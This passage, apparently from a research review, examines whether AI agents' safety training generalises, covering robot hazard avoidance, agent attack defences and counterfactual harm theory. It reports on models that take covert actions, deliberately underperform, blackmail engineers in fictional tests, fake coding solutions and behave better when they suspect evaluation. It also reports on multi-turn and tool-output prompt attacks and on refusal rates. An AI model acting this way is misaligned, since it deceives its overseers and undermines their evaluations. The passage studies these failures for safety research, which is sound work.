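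Without matched controls, though, the improvement could also come from a general tendency to avoid furniture. The robot's behaviour on impossible tasks fits that explanation. It explored cautiously for a while and then often stopped, with an average cost of 2.20, whereas FLaRe kept going and averaged 71.68. This restraint is useful around breakable objects, but it doesn't require the robot to recognise which objects support others. Liu and colleagues also note that SafeVLA's evaluation lacks a matched comparison of layouts.

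### SafeVLA outside its training distribution

The main tests outside the training distribution changed only appearance: the colours of the rooms, the lighting and the materials of the objects. In the object-finding task, these changes raised the cost from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2. In the pick-up task, new colours raised it from 0.4 to 1.8, but all three changes together left it at 0.4, which suggests that chance affected the individual figures. In the combined task, new colours raised the cost to 15.3 from a starting value reported in the paper as both 8.084 and 8.984. The robot remained much safer than the ordinary FLaRe policy had been without any changes. These tests show that its safer behaviour depended only partly on the original look of the rooms, but they did not change the causal relations.

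Zhang and colleagues also tested "unseen safety predicates". They asked GPT-4 to find further kinds of unsafe behaviour in recordings of the robots, and it proposed five: mishandling electrical appliances, pointless repeated movement, getting stuck in doorways, making objects fall and hitting walls. The total cost in these categories was 0.53 for the constrained policy and 11.14 for FLaRe. Most of the harms were not new, however. By the researchers' count, the original five costs already covered between 95 and 100 per cent of the violations in each new category. For example, a robot that had learned to avoid penalised collisions in tight corners would also hit walls less often.

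Another comparison suggests that the robot needed to encounter dangerous arrangements during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without the features that tend to cause accidents, the final cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, and success fell from 86.5 to 64.5 per cent. The simplified scenes also gave the robot less practice at moving between rooms, so the missing hazards may explain only part of the difference.

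### Predicting consequences within reinforcement learning

Some later methods use predicted harm in reinforcement learning. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy with the future safety costs that a video world model predicts for its actions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a reachability critic on safety scores from a vision-language model, and reports a safety cost 57 per cent lower on average than SafeVLA's. Both would be good candidates for a test with matched scenes, because their training signals come from predictions about the whole scene and could in principle reflect how objects support or block one another.

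*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a supervised predictor to estimate how likely and how close an accident is, and a small controller trained with PPO to decide whether to continue, save the current position or return to a saved one. The controller loses reward for accidents and for unnecessary interventions. The system reduced the rate of hazards by 56 to 75 per cent across three base policies. The tests included tasks on which the base policies had not been fine-tuned.

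The controller receives the robot's joint positions, the predicted risks and a few facts about its saved positions, but no images, so it cannot respond to a vase on a book unless the predictor predicts a risk. Lou and colleagues say that the controller can be reused as long as the risk estimates stay accurate, but that the predictor needs labelled examples of each new type of hazard.

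## Language-model agents in unfamiliar situations and tools

A written rule such as "ask before doing anything irreversible" covers cases that are missing from the training examples. An agent that understood the rule could avoid hazards it had never met, and users would not have to name each one, the way the robot filter's user did with the moka pot. Language models already contain a good deal of knowledge about which events are harmful, so training may only have to get them to use it.

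### Rules that the model can read

Language-model agents usually avoid a hazard when the user's instruction describes it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, on tasks where the harm was apparent only on screen, not from the user's request. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 70.9 to 91.6 per cent of tasks without step-by-step reasoning and in 17.5 to 51.9 per cent with it. When the instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the general-purpose models carried out the harmful action in only 1.1 to 22.0 per cent of tasks. They could therefore act on a description of the harm, but often failed to act when it was apparent only on screen.

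A general rule is harder to apply than one that names a specific hazard. Kovalenko and Redchych trained language-model office assistants that received written rules at the start of every task. One rule required them to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. The same rule applied when they used an online shop, but they paid there without asking.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tried penalising the mistakes by training a model to prefer the right next step in pairs such as asking for confirmation and deleting straight away. This cut unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop from 24 to 5, but the model's task completion rate was 16.6 percentage points lower than that of a model that had continued ordinary training. Another version learned to decline requests that none of its tools could serve, but it took 64 irreversible actions in the shop without asking for confirmation, apparently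 because it had become better at deciding whether a tool fitted and no longer paused to ask when one did.

### Learning to reason from written principles

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made the rule part of the model's reasoning. Their *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* is about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because scheming is hard to observe, they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

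Deliberative alignment has two stages. The first is supervised learning. A model receives a task and written principles, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developers keep the good examples, remove the principles from the prompt, and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer without them. The second stage is reinforcement learning. A grader that can read the principles scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

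The principles prohibited the models from acting covertly or justifying violations by citing pressure or conflicting instructions, and required them to raise conflicts between principles with a person. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, chosen to be unlike the training tasks.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
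|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell by a factor of about 30. The figures were measured after both stages, so they do not show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Although the situations were new, the kind of harm was familiar because the principles explicitly ruled out lying, deliberate underperformance and selective disclosure. The result is strong evidence that a model can recognise a described harm in settings it has not trained on, but it provides much less evidence about harms that the description leaves out.

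Schoen and colleagues also gave models a hidden goal before the anti-scheming training. The training largely stopped the models from pursuing that goal, but further probing still brought out misbehaviour.

### Recognising a test

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Test scenarios often have recognisable features, such as a convenient opportunity to cheat next to a conspicuous rule against it. If a model is penalised for covert action only in such scenarios, these features predict the penalty, just as redness did for the lava. The model could then become honest in tests without changing its behaviour elsewhere, and new test environments would not reveal this if they also looked like tests.

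The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be an evaluation of their alignment. To test whether these remarks affected behavior, Schoen and colleagues edited what the reasoning contained about being tested and let the model continue. Only comparing episodes with and without such remarks would be weak evidence, because the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways. The model took covert actions less often when the edited reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it did not.

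An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a trained model acts covertly in 0.1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 2 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of evaluation episodes, the measured rate is 0.48 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real tasks, the rate in those tasks is 1.9 per cent, about four times as high.

The intervention works only on written suspicions, and a model might recognise a test without its reasoning mentioning it. The edited reasoning may also be unlike anything the model would have written itself. Schoen and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out test recognition as a partial cause of the improvement. That seems right, so the size of the effect in ordinary use remains unknown.

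### Explaining why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that Anthropic met when it tried to stop its Claude models from harmful behaviour such as blackmailing engineers in fictional dilemmas. Anthropic reports that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the models' results on a held-out assessment. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, did improve alignment, although this material looked nothing like the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient unless the training also taught the model to explain the behaviour.

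A description can determine which rule a model learns when several rules fit the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a written statement of intended behaviour, then on the usual examples of good conduct. Two models trained on the same examples could generalise to different values, depending on which statement their documents had discussed. In the tile example, rewards alone could not settle whether the agent should avoid redness or damage, but for a language model, documents read beforehand can help to settle this.

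### One tool domain to eight others

The office assistants showed that changing an agent's tools is a harder test of whether its caution depends on surface details. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDiR, a method that protects agents from users who spread a harmful request over several turns so that no single turn looks harmful.

ReDiR adds a safety encoder to a language model whose weights stay fixed. Before each action, the encoder reads the conversation so far and compresses it into eight lists of numbers, which the model receives as extra input. The encoder is a copy of the model with a small set of trainable weights, so it needs almost no additional memory.

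The training examples depend on a verbal description of the harm. Dai and colleagues put the whole harmful aim into one explicit request and sampled eight responses from the unmodified model. They kept the responses that safely ended the task, then trained the encoder to produce the same ending when the aim was spread over a conversation. A second term in the training objective kept the model's behaviour on harmless tasks close to the original. The training is entirely supervised and uses no reward or reinforcement learning.

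Dai and colleagues trained agents on 55 file-system tasks, then tested them on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including a database, a command-line terminal and several websites. The table gives the share of these tasks in which the agent completed the harmful aim.

| Model | Unmodified | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
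| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ToolShield gives the agent written lessons from trying out its tools. MAGE uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model that keeps notes on possible dangers and checks each action. Both had access to the same 55 tasks as ReDiR.

Dai and colleagues counted how often the agent deliberately ended the task before any harm, because a low rate of attack success could simply mean that the agents had stopped working properly. With ReDiR, the agent deliberately ended the task in 85.8 to 98.3 per cent of cases. It also refused none of 50 harmless tasks, but those tasks covered only four domains and none of the websites, so unnecessary refusals on the websites remain unmeasured.

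The experiment tested agents on new tools but did not hold out any kinds of harm from training. All nine domains came from one benchmark with a shared classification of attacks, and Dai and colleagues break down their main results by tool and by how the attack was built, not by the damage it would have done. Destroying data through a terminal may be much the same harm as destroying it through a file-system tool.

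ReDiR also relied on the model's existing knowledge of harm. It used the model's own responses as training targets, so it could only use refusals that the model would already give to a plain request. In a small comparison on 30 harmful tasks, attack success was zero with these targets but 36.7 per cent with responses from a different model, Kimi-K2.5. The encoder seems to have learned to detect when a conversation amounts to something the model would refuse, a skill that can carry over to any tool the model understands.

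Hazard avoidance transferred much less when the threat itself changed. In AgentDojo, another benchmark, the malicious instructions come from material the agent reads through its tools instead of from the user. ReDiR lowered attack success from 20.7 to 13.1 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, from 17.1 to 11.8 for Ministral-3-8B and from 4.1 to 3.5 for Gemma-4-E4B. MAGE brought all three to 1.2 per cent or less, but its agents completed fewer legitimate tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the share completed fell from 83.5 to 69.1 per cent.

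### Reinforcement learning against some harms, tests on others

No published study from 2026 appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a tool-using agent to avoid some kinds of harm and then tested it on kinds deliberately left out of training. Two studies come close in different ways.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents with reinforcement learning. They generated 2,353 training tasks, most of them harmful, from a list of risk categories. Each task had its own checklist, with headings for tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. An agent that met a weighted share p of the criteria under a heading scored 2p − 1, so a share of three quarters earned 0.5. The agent attempted each task eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for that task.

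Reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four outside safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, while its accuracy in ordinary tool use fell only from 83.7 to 79.5 per cent. GLM-4.7-Flash improved less, with its risk score falling from 37.1 to 28.2 per cent. Training a comparison model to imitate safe examples made it more vulnerable on one benchmark, where the success rate of instructions hidden in tool outputs rose from 5.5 to 21.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning lowered that rate to 0.1 per cent. The imitation examples came from another model, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

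These benchmarks were independent of the training tasks, but the results do not separate harms that the risk categories covered from harms they missed. Loye and colleagues warn that their agents may still fail on new attacks outside those categories.

The other study changed the subject matter more sharply. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health. They rewarded traits such as honesty, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction, and each conversation came with written criteria for a good response. They also trained a baseline model for the same computing time on ordinary data alone.

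The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline. On impossible coding tasks, where a model might fake a solution, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher scores mean less cheating). Its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663.

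Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested a model trained on the same traits in twelve domains. When they used the same conversations for training but rewarded only general helpfulness, none of the representative evaluations improved significantly, so the reward mattered as well as the subject of the conversations. The model trained on the traits refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9 per cent of responses on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2 per cent. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Refusals do not explain the whole gain, since the model still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that both models answered.

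Jagadeesh and colleagues left a domain out of training, but they did not leave out a trait and then test for the harm that the trait prevents. Honesty, for example, is the same trait in medicine and in code. The health training also did not involve tools, although the model trained in twelve domains became less deceptive when using them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also used 16 evaluations built from real user data to check whether the model was recognizing tests. The twelve-domain model beat the baseline on 14 of the 16, with an average gain of 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations. If both averages give every evaluation equal weight, the gain on the other 37 was about 11.5 points, roughly three times as large. The evaluations built from user data may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved better where it could tell that it was being tested. The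 study does not rule out the second explanation.

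## What theory says about harms that reward does not distinguish

A reward that counts deaths treats a death that a drug caused in the same way as one that the drug failed to prevent. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a mathematical definition of harm that separates the two. In their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than a default action would have, such as giving no treatment. The expected harm is

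harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(action))

U(action) measures how good the outcome is for the person, and U(default) measures how good it would have been for that person under the default action. The max stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Benefit has the same formula with the two terms swapped. SafeLife's side-effect score was based on a similar comparison, with doing nothing as the default.

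### Two drugs with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease from which half of patients recover untreated. Drug 1 has a 60 per cent chance of curing a patient and otherwise has no effect. Drug 2 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction, which is equally common among those who would have recovered anyway and those who would not. For 100 patients, this gives:

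| | No treatment | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Recover only because of the drug | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Total recoveries | 50 | 80 | 80 |

Benefit minus harm is 30 patients for both drugs (30 − 0 and 40 − 10). Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so an agent that maximises recoveries has no preference between the drugs. They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, drug 1 scores 0.8 and drug 2 scores 0.7.

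The harm from drug 2 depends on who has the allergy. The drug would harm nobody if only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, but 20 in 100 if only patients who would have recovered were allergic. The recovery rates would be 50 and 80 per cent in every case, so even a perfect clinical trial that recorded only recoveries and deaths could not show which one was true.

### Why outcome-based objectives can fail after a shift

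A designer could give a death after drug 2 a worse score than a death after drug 1. That would work for these two drugs, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such scoring works in every environment. Their theorem covers any objective, including ordinary return, that averages a score based only on the situation, the action and the outcome.

They call an action strictly harmful if another action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. According to the theorem, every outcome-based objective has some shifted environment in which maximising it can lead to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains there. The shift changes only how outcomes follow from actions. The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and that the default and two other actions overlap in value, meaning that the best outcome of each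 is better than the worst outcome of the others. The proof can be illustrated with two new drugs, A and B:

1. Choose an environment in which patients have a 50 per cent chance of recovery with A, with B or untreated, and these chances are independent. Each drug then harms 25 per cent of patients, who die with it but would have recovered untreated.
2. Keep every recovery rate at 50 per cent, but change which patients recover with A. If they are the same patients who would have recovered untreated, A harms nobody. If they are exactly the other patients, A harms 50 per cent.
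3. B still harms 25 per cent, so A is the less harmful drug in the first of these environments and the more harmful one in the second.
4. The objective depends only on the rates, so it ranks A and B the same way in both environments. Whichever drug it prefers is the more harmful one in one of them. If it has no preference, it permits the more harmful drug in both.

The proof restricts the agent to the two drugs. Without this restriction, an objective that always scored the default action highest would be a counterexample, because the default causes no harm compared with itself. But such an objective would be useless, like a SafeLife penalty so large that the agent stops acting.

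The theorem is weaker than it sounds for an agent that maximises the person's own utility. No other action can have higher expected utility than the one the agent chooses, so its choice can be strictly harmful only if another action has exactly the same expected utility. Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If drug 2 cured 81 per cent of patients, an agent that maximised recoveries would choose it over drug 1 for one extra recovery per hundred patients, although drug 2 would kill 9.5 per hundred who would have lived untreated.

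Penalising risk does not solve the problem. In one example, an assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and can add $10 to the return with certainty. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the extra $10, because it prefers to rescale or cancel the investment however weak or strong the penalty is. Cancelling harms the investor whenever the investment would have done better. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough adds the $10.

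Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the average improvement by only 2 per cent. Penalising variance also led to lower, less harmful doses. But when they changed the model so that untreated patients varied more and higher doses reduced this variation, the same penalty led to a dose that was more harmful and less effective than the one with the best average result.

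The theorem allows retraining, so these failures do not come from poor generalisation. An agent could learn its objective perfectly in the new environment and still choose the more harmful drug.

### Objections to the definition

The definition needs a default action, and the choice of default can determine whether an action counts as harmful. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but few people would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default here is for Alice to keep the clubs. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would be harmful. They compare the default to the control group in a trial, which researchers also have to choose. This answers the objection that the definition is inconsistent, but designers must still decide what people are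 owed in each situation.

Pre-emption is a second difficulty. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the basic formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues therefore define path-specific harm, which leaves out chosen causal paths. In this example, they hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what she actually did, which was to steal nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice had not acted, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

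Choosing which causal routes to count is also a judgement. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents a worse thief from taking $2. In another, someone shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that only the first thief harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues measure direct harm in the first case and total harm in the second, and accept that the causal model alone cannot determine which measure matters.

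*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a different definition, in which an action harms someone only if it causes an outcome below a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues object that a quantitative version of this definition makes drug 1 harmful, because some patients who die after taking it would have survived with drug 2. This result comes from comparing each action with the best available alternative. That comparison may be reasonable for a doctor who knows each patient's allergies, but not for judging the drug in general.

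Another objection, from Sarvet and Stensrud's *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), is that when the outcome is death, a counterfactual approach will generally lead to more deaths than one based on outcomes. If drug 2 cured 85 per cent of patients, for example, it would harm 7.5 per cent. With λ = 1 it would score 0.775, so the agent would choose drug 1 and five more patients in every hundred would die. A defender could answer that people hold doctors to a stricter standard for deaths they cause, and that designers can lower λ. With any λ below about 0.67, the agent would choose drug 2. Their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the two approaches lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial cases.

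Comparing treatments in pairs can also produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects) and imagine three options:

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

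Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better result than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better result than strong ones. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment. This is a problem for rules that count how many people an action harms and change the baseline after each switch. The penalty proposed by Richens and colleagues avoids this problem if the default stays fixed, because each treatment then gets a single score.

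### Estimating a comparison that nobody can observe

Whether a drug harms a patient depends on their outcomes with and without it. Only one of these can be observed, so any estimate of harm rests partly on assumptions. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that even when treatment is as good as random among similar patients, data can determine the average of a counterfactual loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each treatment. Harm does not have this form because it depends on the two outcomes jointly.

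Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on harm when the causal model is unknown. With two possible outcomes, the share of patients harmed cannot exceed either the share who would recover untreated or the share who die when treated. For drug 2, these shares are 50 and 20 per cent, so the limit is 20 per cent. Drug 1 has the same limit, although it harms nobody, so an agent using the limit would again be unable to choose between them.

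Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a sequence of decisions. They subtract a penalty from each recorded outcome, proportional to the estimated chance that the action did worse than a reference action, then train a policy on the adjusted data. If both outcomes follow normal distributions, with means m and m′ for the action and the reference, the chance of harm is

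Φ((m′ − m) / √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′))

where s and s′ are the standard deviations, ρ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With an average gain of 1 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the chance of harm is 24 per cent if ρ = 0 but only about 1 per cent if ρ = 0.9. Data cannot reveal ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Their measure also compares only the immediate outcomes of each step, so it could miss harm that appears later.

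### Causal models in agents that adapt to change

An agent also needs to predict which actions will cause harm. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Such a model records which variables directly influence others, and with what probabilities, so the agent can use it to predict what happens if someone forces a variable to a new value.

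For this theorem, performing well means having low regret, measured in expected utility, under every local intervention (a change to one variable, made regardless of the others' values) and every random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told what has changed but cannot retrain. The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment, and that the agent's decision not influence any environmental variable that affects its utility. Under these conditions, the result holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities balance in a very particular way.

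The proof recovers the causal model from the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot that cannot sense heat must decide whether to put a plastic bowl on a hob. It gains 1 if the hob is cold, loses 3 if it is hot and gets nothing for leaving the bowl elsewhere, so it should use the hob only if the chance of heat is below 25 per cent. An experimenter turns the switch on with probability q, otherwise forces the hob to be cold, and tells the robot q. If the robot stops using the hob once q exceeds 0.3125, it must be acting as if turning the switch on heats the hob 80 per cent of the time (0.25 ÷ 0.3125).

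Other interventions reveal other parts of the model. A robot with low regret will still use a hob that is probably cold if the experimenter shines a red lamp on it, but will not use the hob if the experimenter heats it without making it glow. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities have errors roughly proportional to its regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered model.

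An agent that relied only on redness would have high regret either under the lamp or with the black hob, so an agent that handles all such changes must have learned that heat does the damage. But the theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data fit several causal structures, the agent cannot learn which one is correct without further assumptions. If lava is always red in training, the data fit both redness and heat as the cause of damage, and penalising contact more heavily would not change this. Avoiding one or two new hazards is also much weaker evidence that an agent has learned the cause than low regret under every intervention. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer changes to learn part of the causal model, but they do not prove this.

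The condition on the agent's decision excludes most reinforcement learning tasks. Putting a bowl on a hob does not change whether the hob is hot, but pulling a book from under a vase makes the vase fall, so the theorem does not cover the dangerous scenes in EnvTrap. Richens and Everitt expect that researchers can remove this restriction, and a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims in its title that the result holds "even under mediation". *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that act over many steps in fully observable environments. If such an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals with limited regret, it must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

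### Foreseeing a harm without a reason to avoid it

The causal model theorem guarantees knowledge only of variables that affect the agent's utility, directly or through other variables, including those that influence what the agent observes. In one of Richens and Everitt's diagrams, the model the agent must learn omits a variable outside this group. Whether a vase is broken could be such a variable if it never affects reward. The agent may learn about vases anyway, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

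If the shards slow the robot down, breaking the vase affects its utility, and a robot with low regret under the required changes would have to model the breakage. It would then avoid breaking the vase only to the extent that the delay reduced its utility. If it could sweep the shards aside instantly, it would have no incentive to go around the vase.

An agent with a complete causal model will not necessarily avoid harm. Suppose a medical agent knows how common the allergy to drug 2 is, how many patients would recover untreated and how far these groups overlap. It can then work out that, of every hundred patients given drug 2, the drug kills 10 who would have lived without it. If its objective is to maximise recoveries, it still has no preference between the drugs. Better predictions would not change this, because the objective gives no weight to whether the patients who die would have lived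 untreated.

The same knowledge would let the agent act differently if its objective changed. Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies, without new data, for any objective defined over the model's variables. Designers could therefore add a penalty for harm, and the agent could choose drug 1 immediately. The designers would still have to choose the default action and the size of the penalty. Neither theorem shows that an agent penalised for other harms would adopt such an objective.
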